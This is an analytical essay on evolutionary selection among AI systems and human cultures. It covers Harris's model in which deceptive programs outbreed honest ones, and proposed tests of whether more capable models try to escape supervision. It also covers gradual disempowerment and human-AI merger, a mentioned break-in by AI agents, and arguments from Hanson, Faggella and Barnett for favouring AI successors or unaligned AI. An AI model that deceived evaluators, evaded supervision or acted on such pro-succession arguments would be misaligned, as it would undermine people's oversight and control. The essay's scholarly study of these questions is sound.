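Locked copies resemble the exact copiers that ended evolution in Hintze's experiments. They eventually take over in Harris's model too, but only as average fitness approaches its maximum, whereas Hintze's populations stopped evolving while they still played the block game badly. One reason for the difference is that Harris treats the population as a continuous quantity, so a promising lineage can shrink to a billionth of the population and still recover. In a population of 100 programs, it would be extinct.

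A program can also have high fitness without being useful to people. Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs varies smoothly with their fitness and stays within limits, the population's average usefulness will approach the level expected of the fittest programs. The result no longer holds if a rare program could do unlimited harm, because the expected outcome could then be terrible even if nearly every program were excellent.

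### Selection for deception

Harris also considers what happens when people allocate computing partly on the basis of false impressions. He splits fitness into two parts:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

If η-locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, both parts approach their highest reachable values. The fittest program is best at both, so selection doesn't trade one for the other. Suppose an honest program has a fitness of 3, and an equally capable program gains an extra 2 by misleading its evaluators. If they start in equal numbers and both copy themselves exactly, the deceptive program will be nearly 13 times as common as the honest one after five generations.

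The model bears on Boudry and Friederich's reply about deception. Deception spreads in it even though the programs need no selfish motive at the start and people control the computing throughout. Similarly, a breeder who rewards apparent docility can end up selecting for the appearance of docility rather than docility itself.

But Harris assumes that deception increases fitness, which is the point in dispute. If developers usually caught deceptive programs and gave them less computing power, selection would act against deception. Harris also assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, but a more capable system might be better at deceiving people, or the tools that make systems more capable might also help people detect deception.

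He suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgement, so that there is no evaluator to deceive. He grants that programs could still find ways to score well without doing what their developers wanted. An objective rule can also reward the wrong thing without any deception, as in the arithmetic market, where charging for tokens made the agents less accurate.

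The programs in the model also don't communicate, cooperate or adjust their designs to what people and other programs do. They can't merge or borrow code, though developers already merge models and train them on one another's output. Harris calls his conclusions provisional for these reasons. He also assumes that people control fitness, which Müller and his co-authors fear will stop being true. If AI systems obtained their own computing resources, the mathematics could still apply, but fitness would then reflect how good they were at obtaining those resources.

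### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of this dispute is about words. Boudry and Müller could agree on every fact about how thousands of hobbyists modify a model and still disagree about whether to call the result domestication or ecology. They could also agree on how often a model misleads people but disagree about whether to call that deception. The argument over precaution is about values, since it concerns how much benefit people should give up to avoid an unlikely catastrophe.

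Whether harmful traits help AI systems spread is an empirical question. In the Price equation, it corresponds to the sign of the covariance between a harmful trait and how much a system spreads. Hendrycks expects competition to make this covariance positive. Boudry thinks it is negative because companies retrain models that misbehave. He also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests. Those scores are good evidence only if the models behave as well in use as they do in tests. If companies use the same tests to decide which models to release, they may be selecting only for good behaviour in tests. Researchers could check this with new tests that played no part in training or release decisions.

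Experiments could also test whether selecting for ability weakens control. Researchers could give successive models from one developer the same chances to escape supervision and see whether the more capable ones try more often or succeed in more of their attempts. If they try more often, that would support the idea, which Boudry rejects, that a motive to escape comes with ability. If only their success rate rises, that would support the more modest worry that mistakes become harder to contain.

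To tell whether a trait is spreading by selection, researchers also need to know which systems descend from which. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, merged models and other components. Researchers could then check whether deceptive variants leave more successors than honest ones. But the records would cover only systems whose developers kept them, so investigators would need other ways to trace a program that copied itself without permission.

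## What continued selection might do to human values

The dispute over selfish AI is about how systems will behave over the next years or decades. Several writers have asked what agents would end up wanting if selection kept shaping them for much longer. Nobody can test these forecasts directly, but each depends on conditions that researchers can look for now.

### Agents that know they want descendants

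Hanson's *On Evolved Values* starts from the standard idea that selection favours creatures that do whatever leaves them more descendants in the long run. Such creatures therefore behave roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted to out-reproduce their rivals, at least in the environments where they evolved. They don't need to have this goal in mind, and humans mostly don't. Hanson describes our values as a "big mess of opaque habits and desires".

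Habits can fail when circumstances change, as a taste for sugar does once sugar is cheap. An agent that knew it wanted descendants could work out what to do in situations none of its ancestors had met. Hanson therefore predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

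Whether selection favors reasoning from an explicit goal or relying on habit depends on how often the environment changes. Suppose that agents who reason lose 2% of their offspring in every generation, while agents who rely on habit lose 30% each time the environment changes. The reasoners do better if changes come at least once every 17 generations, and the agents who rely on habit do better if changes are rarer.

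Hanson expects the same result whether the descendants are biological or artificial, and under almost any social arrangement. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection favours those who please the mobs, but pleasing them is only a means of having descendants. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours those who gain influence over it.

Hanson also argues that people aren't necessarily winning just because something they do is catching on. If your actions lead more people to use the colour purple, but your other traits reproduce less than their rivals, he says purple will stop spreading once those traits have declined far enough. This is true only if purple depends on them. The small-family habit in Italy kept spreading because daughters of large families adopted it.

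People may decide that they don't care about winning. Hanson accepts this, but warns that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking fraction of future behaviour. Such behaviour can still grow in total while its share shrinks. If two lineages of equal size each grow by 3% per generation, but one then spends 1% of its resources on other things each time, its share falls from half to less than 1% after 500 generations. By then it is also more than 17,000 times its original size. It would disappear only if the lineages ran out of room and had to compete for what was left.

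Agents with different values can also behave the same way. An agent that loves music and plans far ahead might have as many descendants as it can for now, so that there can be more music later. It would then behave just like an agent that wanted only descendants, and selection would favour neither. The music lover falls behind only when it starts spending resources on music. Hanson allows that maximising reproduction might also serve other values in some equilibria, but he thinks this would be hard to maintain for long.

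Selection will keep pushing values in Hanson's direction only if agents differ in how much they value reproduction, pass these differences on, and have more or fewer descendants because of them. New variation must also keep appearing. Hintze's populations of language models stopped changing once the models copied themselves perfectly, so selection can end without anyone deciding to end it. The main step in Hanson's argument would look doubtful if, in experiments, evolving agents in changing environments kept separate drives for many thousands of generations and outcompeted rivals that explicitly aimed to have descendants.

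### Bostrom's scenarios and the case for global control

Hanson thinks the only way out is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. This would require a strong government over all of civilisation, and it would work only until that civilisation met expansionist aliens, whom he calls "grabby". He fears that such a society would slowly decay while holding on to its old values, and he doesn't think the benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

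The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a similar mechanism in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), but he drew the opposite lesson. He explored two scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent things but removes what people care about.

In one scenario, people have uploaded their minds and run on computers as detailed copies of their brains. An upload can hire a specialised module to do its arithmetic, then another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose out to competitors. Eventually the economy consists of modules that trade with one another, and perhaps none of them is conscious.

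In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but stop enjoying things. Humour, dancing, art and play may have evolved partly because they are hard-to-fake signs of a healthy body or a quick mind. If future minds could prove their abilities with less effort, for example by letting a trusted party inspect them, agents that never played would have more time for work and reproduction.

Both scenarios require the valued thing to be a burden that agents can shed. If consciousness comes with any system that can plan and learn well enough, selection for those abilities will preserve it. Nobody knows whether it does, and there is no agreed test that would reveal its loss. The arithmetic market that charged for tokens is a small example of selection against a burden, since it removed the agents that wrote out their working.

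Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits evolution favours. Carrying it out would take what he called a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which might be a democratic world government. A singleton could practise domesticated selection on a global scale by taxing agents that lacked the valued traits or subsidising those that had them, so that conscious and playful agents would no longer be at a disadvantage.

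Bostrom and Hanson agree that uncontrolled competition can replace present values, and that only something like a world government could prevent this. They disagree about whether preventing it is worth the drawbacks. They also fear different losses, since an agent that valued only its descendants could still be conscious and enjoy its life.

Hanson's remark about governments is a good objection to Bostrom's plan. A subsidy for enjoyment would favour agents that appeared to enjoy themselves, much as computing power went to deceptive programs in Harris's model. But Hanson goes too far in saying that evolution has to stop. For thousands of years, breeders have changed which traits selection favours without stopping selection, and a world government could do the same as long as it judged the traits correctly and resisted capture by the agents it judged.

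### Cultures that drift off the road

Hanson's forecasts for the next few centuries are almost the reverse. He worries that selection on human cultures has become too weak. *Our Big Oops* compares culture to a car, which stays on the road only if it isn't going too fast for the bends and the driver's reactions. Hanson argues that culture stays adaptive if there is enough variety and selection for how fast the environment and the culture itself are changing.

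He has a particular part of culture in mind. A person or a firm can try out a new tool alone, and he thinks tools and business practices still evolve very well. Norms that everyone enforces on everyone else are harder to vary. Hanson compares them to the features that define a species, and thinks that selection can improve them only by acting on many separate societies. By his account, all four conditions have worsened:

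| Condition | Three hundred years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, under one dominant elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and pandemics often destroyed cultures, and neighbours replaced them | Cultures hardly ever die |
| Change in the environment | Population doubled in about a thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than twenty |
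| Change from within | Peasants were reluctant to change | People admire activists who campaign for large changes |

Differences in fertility are the main selection pressure left on whole cultures, and they take centuries to have much effect. Meanwhile, Hanson expects norms to drift at random and also to slide back towards older human tendencies. Culture may have trained people out of laziness and selfishness, and rich societies may be returning to the ways of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war, religion and childbearing. Many people would welcome many of these changes, and a change can be maladaptive, meaning likely to reduce a lineage's future presence, without being bad.

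Low fertility is his strongest example. He finds it believable that the same process explains rising mental illness, drug addiction and overspending on medicine, but each has other possible causes, and he doesn't test which is right.

If current trends continued, he says, the world's population and economy would soon peak and innovation would stop. The Amish and the Haredim, two insular religious groups that have been doubling about every twenty years, would dominate within a few centuries. They would then grow rich and peaceful, form a new monoculture and start to drift themselves.

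Fertility can select between cultures only if children keep their parents' norms. A group that doubles every twenty years grows nearly 33,000-fold in three centuries, but only about 440-fold if an extra quarter of each generation leaves. In the discussion below the forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, one reader suggests that the Amish could lose members in this way, with liberal groups splitting off as the population grows.

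Better evidence on variety would also help. Bell and colleagues' survey figures showed that neighbouring countries still differ in culture, but not whether the differences are shrinking. Repeated surveys that found steady or growing differences would count against the supposed monoculture. A lasting recovery in fertility within the countries where it has fallen would also count against it, because Hanson expects the correction to come mainly from other cultures replacing theirs.

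### Drift or selection, and adaptive for what?

Tyler was criticising this thesis when he complained that "drift" is the wrong word. He writes in On Memetics that some parasitic ideas use up their hosts quickly, as the Ebola virus does, while others merely sterilise people and redirect their effort into spreading the idea. These are effects of selection, which can be strong, rather than drift.

If norms were drifting at random, we would expect fertility to rise in some societies and fall in others. It has fallen in most of the world, which suggests a shared cause, such as selection among competing ideas or the changes in wages and schooling that economists emphasise. The decline also fits Hanson's account of a slide back towards forager habits. His "drift" is therefore broader than the biologists' term because it includes directional change, which matters most for fertility.

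Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a parent. Suppose ten societies of equal size all survive, and the small-family habit spreads inside each of them. The entire change counts as transmission if the parents are whole societies, but much of it counts as selection if the parents are the people whom others imitate. So Tyler and Hanson can both be right, Tyler about practices and Hanson about societies.

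Calling a practice "adaptive" means little without naming the lineage and the period. A reader commenting on Hanson's *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complains that he uses the word for several things at once. It can mean that a culture is good at spreading itself, that it helps its members have children, or that an AI system earns its owner enough to get copied. A firm might demand such long hours that its staff have few children. If other firms copy it because it is profitable, its practices are adaptive for fifty years, while its employees' family lines shrink. Over three hundred years the practices might die out too, if nobody is left to work there, or they might continue with machines.

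The forum post makes a related criticism. If the Amish replace today's liberal culture, selection is working as it should, so it is unclear who has a problem. Hanson replies that people value things about their culture that would be lost, just as Romans who liked their own culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the problem is losing those things, and that maladaptation matters only because it causes the loss. Making culture adaptive by discarding the same things wouldn't help the people who valued them.

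### Why Hanson hopes AI might help

This weakens Hanson's most hopeful suggestion. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he notes that most people resist letting markets control more of human life but seem more willing to let markets control AI systems. If AI systems reach roughly human-level ability before civilisation declines, the firms they run could develop their own cultures, and competition would remove the cultures that worked badly. *Our Big Oops* adds that such systems would naturally earn only about enough to cover their own upkeep, so there would be little surplus to sustain a failing culture.

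Hanson says two attitudes could prevent this. People who love AI systems too much might protect them from markets, as they protect themselves. People who fear them too much might force them to follow human culture in the name of alignment. He prefers to treat AI as neither sacred nor satanic. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says that if digital minds inherit our mix of attitudes toward change, he has no reason to expect them to drift at a very different rate from people. Strict human control might therefore prolong drift for everyone, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety work.

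Hanson's suggestion requires AI cultures to differ, to persist when systems are copied, and to fail when they perform badly. If most firms rented their systems from the same few developers, the AI economy could become another monoculture. Evidence that AI-run firms kept different norms, and that the more successful norms spread, would support his suggestion.

Hanson's suggestion could succeed on these terms and still leave people worse off. A reader objects that the most obvious adaptation for an AI culture would be to cut humans out. If *On Evolved Values* is right, strong and lasting competition among AI systems would eventually produce agents that valued reproduction above all. Hanson can consistently accept both conclusions because he thinks stopping evolution would be worse, but someone who wants to preserve a present culture has much less reason to accept them.

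### When culture no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns about the kind of AI culture that Hanson hopes for. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Firms pay people because they need workers, and governments educate citizens and listen to them partly because they need taxes and soldiers. If machines met these needs, the paper argues, firms and governments would be under less pressure to serve people, and losing influence in one area would make losing it in the others more likely.

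The argument about culture starts from Boyd and Richerson's theory, in which customs can spread without benefiting anyone. But until now every custom has needed people to carry it. A custom that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to other communities, which limited how harmful customs could become.

AI systems could sustain an ideology that harms its human followers, much as bats can sustain a disease that kills people too quickly to persist in humans alone. Suppose that an ideology ruins half of its followers in each generation, and each of the others passes it on to one and a half people on average. A hundred followers become 75 after one generation and fewer than six after ten. If AI systems, which the ideology doesn't harm, recruit another 50 people per generation, the number of followers instead grows to about 200 and stays there, although the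 ideology is just as destructive as before.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to change what spreads as well. Once machines create, pass on and choose between cultural products, selection may favour whatever is easy for machines to understand and transmit. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B.

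Sydney may be less of a lineage than this suggests. Fiction about unstable machines is much older than Bing, so a later model might rebuild the character from general knowledge rather than copy it from the Sydney texts. Training one model with those texts and another without them would help distinguish the two explanations. Companies also now modify their products to keep the character out, so people are still selecting against it.

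Speed is a separate danger, even if people still choose what spreads. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam and the pull of social media. AI systems could produce and test persuasive ideas so quickly that people would have no time to develop resistance.

The outcome might be mild or severe. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are thriving in some ways while their influence over the surrounding society is small. In the severe outcome, machines would make culture mainly for one another, and people could no longer understand it or benefit from it.

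The claim that competition between communities used to limit harmful customs is plausible, but it relies on cultural group selection, which even good field evidence, such as Handley and Mathew's work in Kenya, only partly supports. Such competition also protects less than the claim suggests, because low fertility has spread widely even though it reduces the number of future carriers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That may not hold, because if economies and governments deteriorated badly enough, they might stop building the chips and power stations that AI depends on. Culture carried by machines would then lose its carriers too.

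For the forecast to come true, AI systems must keep taking over the making and choosing of culture, and people who refuse to use them must fall behind. The best sign would be ideas that kept spreading between machines after people had lost interest in them. If machine-made songs and arguments spread only while people liked them, people would still be deciding which survived, although they might choose badly. The experiment in which later generations lost a better strategy inherited from an algorithm gives some reason to doubt the forecast, because it shows that human habits can still filter out what machines contribute. But it tested only one planning task and included no machines that could pass the strategy on themselves.

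### One individual made of people and machines

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that humans and AI could eventually become a single evolutionary individual. Their precedent is the complex cell, which began when one microbe started living inside another. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI acted as the centre for information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs in AI's influence on careers and the choice of partners, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

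Dependence alone would not create a new individual. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, requires the combination itself to vary, reproduce and pass on its features, so that selection can act on human and machine together. He distinguishes three routes:

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the combination reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems shape human life | No, people retrain and update it | No, though it changes which people do well |
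| AI lineages form partnerships with people | Yes, independently | Yes, if the partnership becomes stable enough |
| Children inherit AI systems from their parents | Only as part of the human lineage | Yes, if children's systems resemble their parents' |

Rainey places today's language models on the first route. The family trees on Hugging Face show that some models have descendants, but people produce those descendants, so the models fit his description of systems that don't reproduce independently.

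On the second route, AI lineages could have interests of their own, and the partnership would need some way to punish cheats or choose partners. In biology, something that arises inside a lineage can also leave it and become a threat. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as one animal's cells and now spread from animal to animal as a lineage that harms its hosts.

Rainey considers the third route the clearest case. His example is a society in which every child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used. The AI doesn't have to be encoded in anyone's DNA, but a stable rule must determine who inherits what. If every child got the newest model from the same company, children's systems would resemble their parents' no more than anyone else's, and the combination of human and AI would have no heredity.

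Software updates are a further obstacle. A human generation lasts about 25 years, so a system updated twice a year would go through about 50 updates in that time. If each update preserved 95% of what a family had built up in its system, about 8% would remain by the next generation, compared with 78% if each preserved 99.5%.

The partnership might also be safer if a system could pass only from parent to child, because it would then do well when the family did. A system that can move freely between users may spread without benefiting any of them. Tyler reasons the same way about parasitic ideas.

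Hochberg says that such a transition would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in earlier ones the parts also lost autonomy and more complex and stable forms of life resulted. But the stability of the whole does little for a part that loses control. In the origin of complex cells, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which directs the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position. Having created AI would not protect them, since selection acts on the combination regardless of where its parts came from.

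He thinks businesses may provide a path. Firms compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system held a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and build a similar firm. Markets would then select among these combinations of AI and staff, and firms would tend to keep the people who complied with the system's decisions.

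The possibility about firms would be the easiest of these to check. Researchers could record which AI-run firms were copied from which, then compare their routines and how many offshoots each one left. If offshoots soon resembled their competitors as closely as they resembled their parent firms, or if a firm's success had no effect on how often people copied it, selection would have little to act on.

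## Whether descent gives people a reason to favour AI successors

In most of these forecasts, people have less influence over the future, and in some there are no people at all. Hanson still thinks it would be a mistake to resist AI successors, because he regards them as humanity's descendants. That conclusion depends on the last two steps of his argument, that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants (step 4) and that people should therefore indulge AI (step 5).

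### Settlers in space

Hanson also thinks that evolution makes creatures wary of rivals who live alongside them, and he suspects that people are misapplying this wariness to AI. He writes in Quillette that recent progress made human-level machines seem real, which set off an old fear of powerful strangers, and people now talk about AI as if hostile aliens were coming. He says this fear makes sense for competitors but is "a huge evolutionary mistake" when directed at one's own descendants.

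Hanson compares the fear of AI to an argument against space travel. Someone might argue that nobody should be allowed to leave Earth because, although Earth dominates space for now, space is much bigger, and settlers there would eventually dominate Earth and might kill everyone on it. Hanson replies that space has no settlers yet. Anyone alive today might have descendants in either place, so there can be no general evolutionary reason to take Earth's side. He thinks AI is similar, except that AI systems will spread through the range of possible minds instead of through physical space.

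He allows one exception, which is that people might reasonably be hostile to settlement if they expected their own descendants to be badly suited to space. This exception matters much more for AI, because people's biological descendants could live in space but could not be AIs. Anyone who cares about their biological line already knows it will be on the human side. Hanson would answer that people pass on most of what they are through culture, but the historical evidence supports only the weaker claim that culture and genes both matter a great deal.

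He also says that people are giving AI systems a liking for things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty because they want to share a world with these systems. He says the systems will pass the same tendencies on when they help build new ones. Current models take up human knowledge more reliably than human values, so the inheritance may be uneven.

Hanson ranks which descendants are most worth indulging by several criteria, and the most relevant here is how little harm they do to other descendants. An AI system that drove people's grandchildren into poverty would do badly on it. Applying his standard therefore requires an estimate of how much harm AI successors would do, which we can't get from knowing that they are descendants. He also doesn't say how much weight each criterion should get, so the standard can't rank a harmful system that inherits a lot against a harmless one that inherits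 little.

### Parents, offspring and cuckoos

Step 4 is too strong as a general statement about evolved creatures, because some animals have plenty of descendants without caring for all their young. A female cod releases millions of eggs and gives them no care, and adult cod eat young cod. Burying beetles feed their larvae, but they eat some of them when the brood is too big for the food supply.

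Biologists explain such differences with a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964. Selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the two are to share a gene than random members of the population. It is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/16 for a great-great-grandchild. So even among biological descendants, the rule predicts less help for more distant ones. It favours helping a great-great-grandchild only if the benefit is more than 16 times the cost.

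Parents and children can also have conflicting interests, as Robert Trivers showed in 1974 using weaning. Suppose another month of milk gives a calf 2 units of benefit but deprives its mother's future calves of 3. The mother is equally related to all her calves, so selection favours mothers who stop. But a calf shares only half its genes with a full sibling, so the loss counts as 1.5 units for the calf, which is less than its gain of 2. Selection therefore favours calves that keep demanding milk after their mothers have reason to refuse. Descent does not remove conflict over resources, even when it is undisputed.

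Animals can't inspect one another's genes, so they rely on cues to recognise kin. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. The warbler responds to the chick's presence in the nest and to its rapid begging call, which sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers. People use cues too. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported in 2007 that people were more willing to help a sibling if they had seen their mother caring for that sibling as a newborn. Among people who hadn't, those who had lived with the sibling for more years as children were more willing to help.

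Parents can favour a child because of their relationship, even without descent. In a 2007 study of American families, Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell found that couples with adopted children invested about as much in them as other couples invested in their biological children. Hanson could count adopted children as descendants because they inherit a lot of their parents' culture, but parents love an adopted baby before it has learned anything from them.

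If indulgence depends on cues and relationships, people's feelings about an AI system may have little to do with its ancestry. People might become devoted to a talking toy with a baby's face that had inherited almost nothing from them, yet feel little for a program in a data centre that had learned from everything they ever wrote. A system could also exploit these cues, as the cuckoo does.

Hanson has a good reply to some of this. He complains that people don't feel indulgent towards AI, and never claimed that they already do. On this reading, step 4 describes which instincts selection favours in the long run, and people who fear AI resemble parents who have failed to recognise their own young. But the argument then requires that people who indulge AI systems would have more descendants, relative to other people, than if they ignored those systems.

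It is doubtful that descent gives people a reason to favour an AI system that descends from everyone. Suppose ten people have two children each, and an AI economy trained equally on the writing of all ten will count as ten further descendants for each of them. Everyone then has 12 descendants. If one person has one child fewer to help pay for the AI, that person has 11 and the other nine still have 12. Selection works against paying, because the people who don't pay gain just as many AI descendants. Hamilton's rule gives the same result, since all ten are equally related to the system.

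The calculation changes if people can make AI resemble them in particular. Existing models answer more like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries than like people in most others, so some cultures may have more to gain than the rest. A society that built AI could also outgrow one that refused to. Hanson's evolutionary case therefore gives developers and their cultures a stronger reason to favour AI successors than it gives humanity in general.

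### Heretics and black sheep

The evidence about parents mostly concerns biological descendants. Hanson's argument works only if people are also indulgent towards anything that inherits a culture and then changes it, but human groups often treat people who do this very harshly. Many Amish communities shun baptised members who leave the church but usually not people who leave before baptism, even though the baptised members have taken on more of the tradition.

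In 1988 the psychologists José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens found something similar when they asked Belgian students to rate likeable and unlikeable people from different groups. The students rated likeable Belgians above likeable North Africans, but unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans. Shared group membership made their judgements more extreme in both directions, which the researchers called the black sheep effect.

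Selection itself may explain this. A tradition that tolerates every variation can soon lose whatever made it work, so traditions whose members punish departures may last longer. Selection on cultures could then favour hostility towards descendants that differ greatly, which is the opposite of what Hanson expects.

Tolerating changes in a cultural descendant can also be beneficial. A teacher may take pride in a student who overturns the teacher's theory, and a religion that accepts local variations can spread to more places. Whether people tolerate a cultural descendant seems to depend on what it has changed and whether it threatens them, so how AI systems behave matters more than their ancestry.

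### Which lineage?

Tyler's complaint that Hanson doesn't say which lineage he means also counts against the moral argument. In On Memetics, he describes an organism as having many separate lines of inheritance, each with its own generations. AI systems are likely to inherit people's ideas but not their DNA, unless someone makes a considerable effort to preserve it. Fearing that AI will end the human germ line is therefore not an evolutionary mistake. Tyler calls this fear "one lineage complaining about competition with another lineage".

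He adds that Hanson's definition would also make the bacteria that leave a person's gut that person's descendants, and nobody thinks people should indulge those. Hanson can answer this as he answered the example of the pebbles, because gut bacteria inherit almost none of a person's features and so come low in his ranking.

In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he also answers people who dislike AI successors for being different. He points out that beliefs, values and styles of thought have changed enormously over history, and increasingly fast. Even without AI, people's biological descendants would eventually have very different minds, so anyone who accepts those descendants can't reject AI systems merely for being different.

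But Tyler objects to the human lineage ending, not to descendants being different from us. A couple could accept that their great-grandchildren will have unfamiliar values and still want to have great-grandchildren. Telling them that a machine will carry on their sense of humour doesn't address that wish. The objection matters less if machines and people can both flourish, because no one then has to choose between the lineages, and it matters most if AI systems leave no room for people.

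### Descendants who are also rivals

Hanson classes future AI systems as descendants because they don't yet exist. But whether something is a descendant depends on what caused it, and a descendant can also be a rival if it competes for the same things as its ancestors. In 1553 the Ottoman sultan Suleiman had his son Mustafa killed because he feared that Mustafa would take the throne, and Mustafa may well have been a rival.

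Hanson concedes part of this in Quillette, where he says that once people live both on Earth and in space, it might make sense for each side to promote itself. AI systems and living people would coexist in the same way, so his distinction can protect AI systems only until they arrive. People can also foresee a rivalry. Before training an apprentice, a shopkeeper knows that the apprentice might one day open a shop across the road, and can take this into account.

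His better reply is that the rivalry needn't be deadly. He argues that automation has mostly advanced through many small gains, that developers monitor and test AI agents closely, and that AI systems would have to change suddenly and radically to try to kill everyone. AI systems also needn't act as a bloc. Clever people don't unite against everyone else, though in principle they could. They don't think of themselves as one side, and they mostly compete and cooperate with people of all kinds.

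The strength of these reasons to expect less danger depends on the evidence. Hanson wrote in 2023 that AI systems were at least decades away from being able to replace people at most job tasks, but that looks much less certain after three years of rapid progress. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a reason not to rely on close monitoring, though it was very far from an attempt to kill everyone.

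In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains Hanson's charge of prejudice. People fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think the systems are more likely to murder, overthrow governments and break property rights, and more likely to pursue values that would make the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks the systems are no worse than future humans in either respect, so he concludes that the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

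Carlsmith thinks the real dispute is whether AI systems would be worse. If they would be, the extra fear of them is not arbitrary. Hanson calls them descendants and his critics call them aliens, but neither label shows whether they are dangerous. Hanson says in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that people who feel partial to humans tend to see AI systems as more different from humans and more like one another, and that seeing them this way makes people more partial.

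### What selection favours and what people value

Even if fear of AI were an evolutionary mistake, it might not be a mistake of any other kind, because natural selection doesn't oblige anyone to adopt its results as a goal. People who use contraception, join celibate orders or die saving strangers often leave fewer biological descendants than they could have, but most of them weren't trying to leave as many as possible.

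Hanson's argument is more persuasive as advice to people who already want to influence the distant future. If they care whether their music, laws and jokes survive, and AI systems are the most likely to carry them on, they have a reason to support those systems. The argument gives no reason to people without that aim, as one reader of the Overcoming Bias post complains. The reader says instinct and tradition have taught many people to want biological descendants, and calling AI systems descendants does not transfer that wish to them.

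Hanson might also argue that knowing where a fear comes from should weaken it. If people fear strange minds only because such fear once kept their ancestors alive, the fear is weak evidence that AI is bad. Philosophers call this evolutionary debunking. But it applies just as much to the instinct to indulge descendants, which also exists because it helped people's ancestors reproduce, so anyone who dismisses the fear on these grounds can't then rely on that instinct.

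Debunking arguments can also cast doubt on Hanson's opponents' position. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it far from obvious that developers should align AI with human preferences, since humans include sociopaths and sadists. Evolution also shaped much of what the rest of us want. These are reasons to examine human preferences before building them into a powerful system, but not reasons to favour a successor with different ones.

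### Whom people want to come after them

Many people do care about successors they are not related to. In *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined that everyone became infertile. Nobody alive would die any sooner, but no more people would ever be born. Scheffler thought that many activities would then seem pointless, even to people who never wanted children. The philosopher Agnes Callard put this case to Hanson in *Future Generations*, an episode of their podcast, Minds Almost Meeting.

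This gives Hanson some support, because it suggests that people want others to take up their work, whether or not they are biologically related. It would support him more if AI successors could take the place of human ones, as they might for some projects. A mathematician who learned that machines would continue the subject for a million years might be consoled, but someone looking for a cure for a childhood disease would not be, because there would be no more children to cure.

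Another reader of Hanson's post thinks people rarely care about descendants as such. In this reader's view, people love particular people, and they feel something for humanity in general because humans share traits such as the capacity for human-like experience. If that is right, people would not feel the same way about an AI system that experienced nothing, however much culture it had inherited. Someone with this view might accept a conscious AI system as a successor while caring very little about its origins.

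Hanson can reply that his own standard includes shared traits, since he favours descendants that inherit more features. But he counts features in general, while the reader cares about only a few. A system could have many human habits of speech and still lack the features the reader cares about.

### Worthy successors

Several writers accept or consider accepting AI successors for reasons that have little to do with descent. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella coined the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future. He has written that he wants minds as far above people as people are above rodents. His standard is superiority, which an AI system could meet or fail regardless of what it had learned from people.

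Guests on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, apply different standards. In *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astrophysicist Martin Rees makes consciousness the condition for stepping aside, as the title suggests. He regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. Carlsmith, according to the notes to his episode, sees a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation in which AI helps people think more clearly and does not replace them. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson repeats his fear that the present world order can no longer adapt and will be replaced by one that can.

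Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, takes a sympathetic view of AI successors in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Barnett starts from total utilitarianism, the theory that the best future is the one with the greatest total wellbeing or the most satisfied preferences. Under this theory, it does not matter whose preferences are satisfied. So if unaligned systems, meaning those that do not share human preferences, would satisfy their own preferences, aligning them with human ones is not clearly an improvement.

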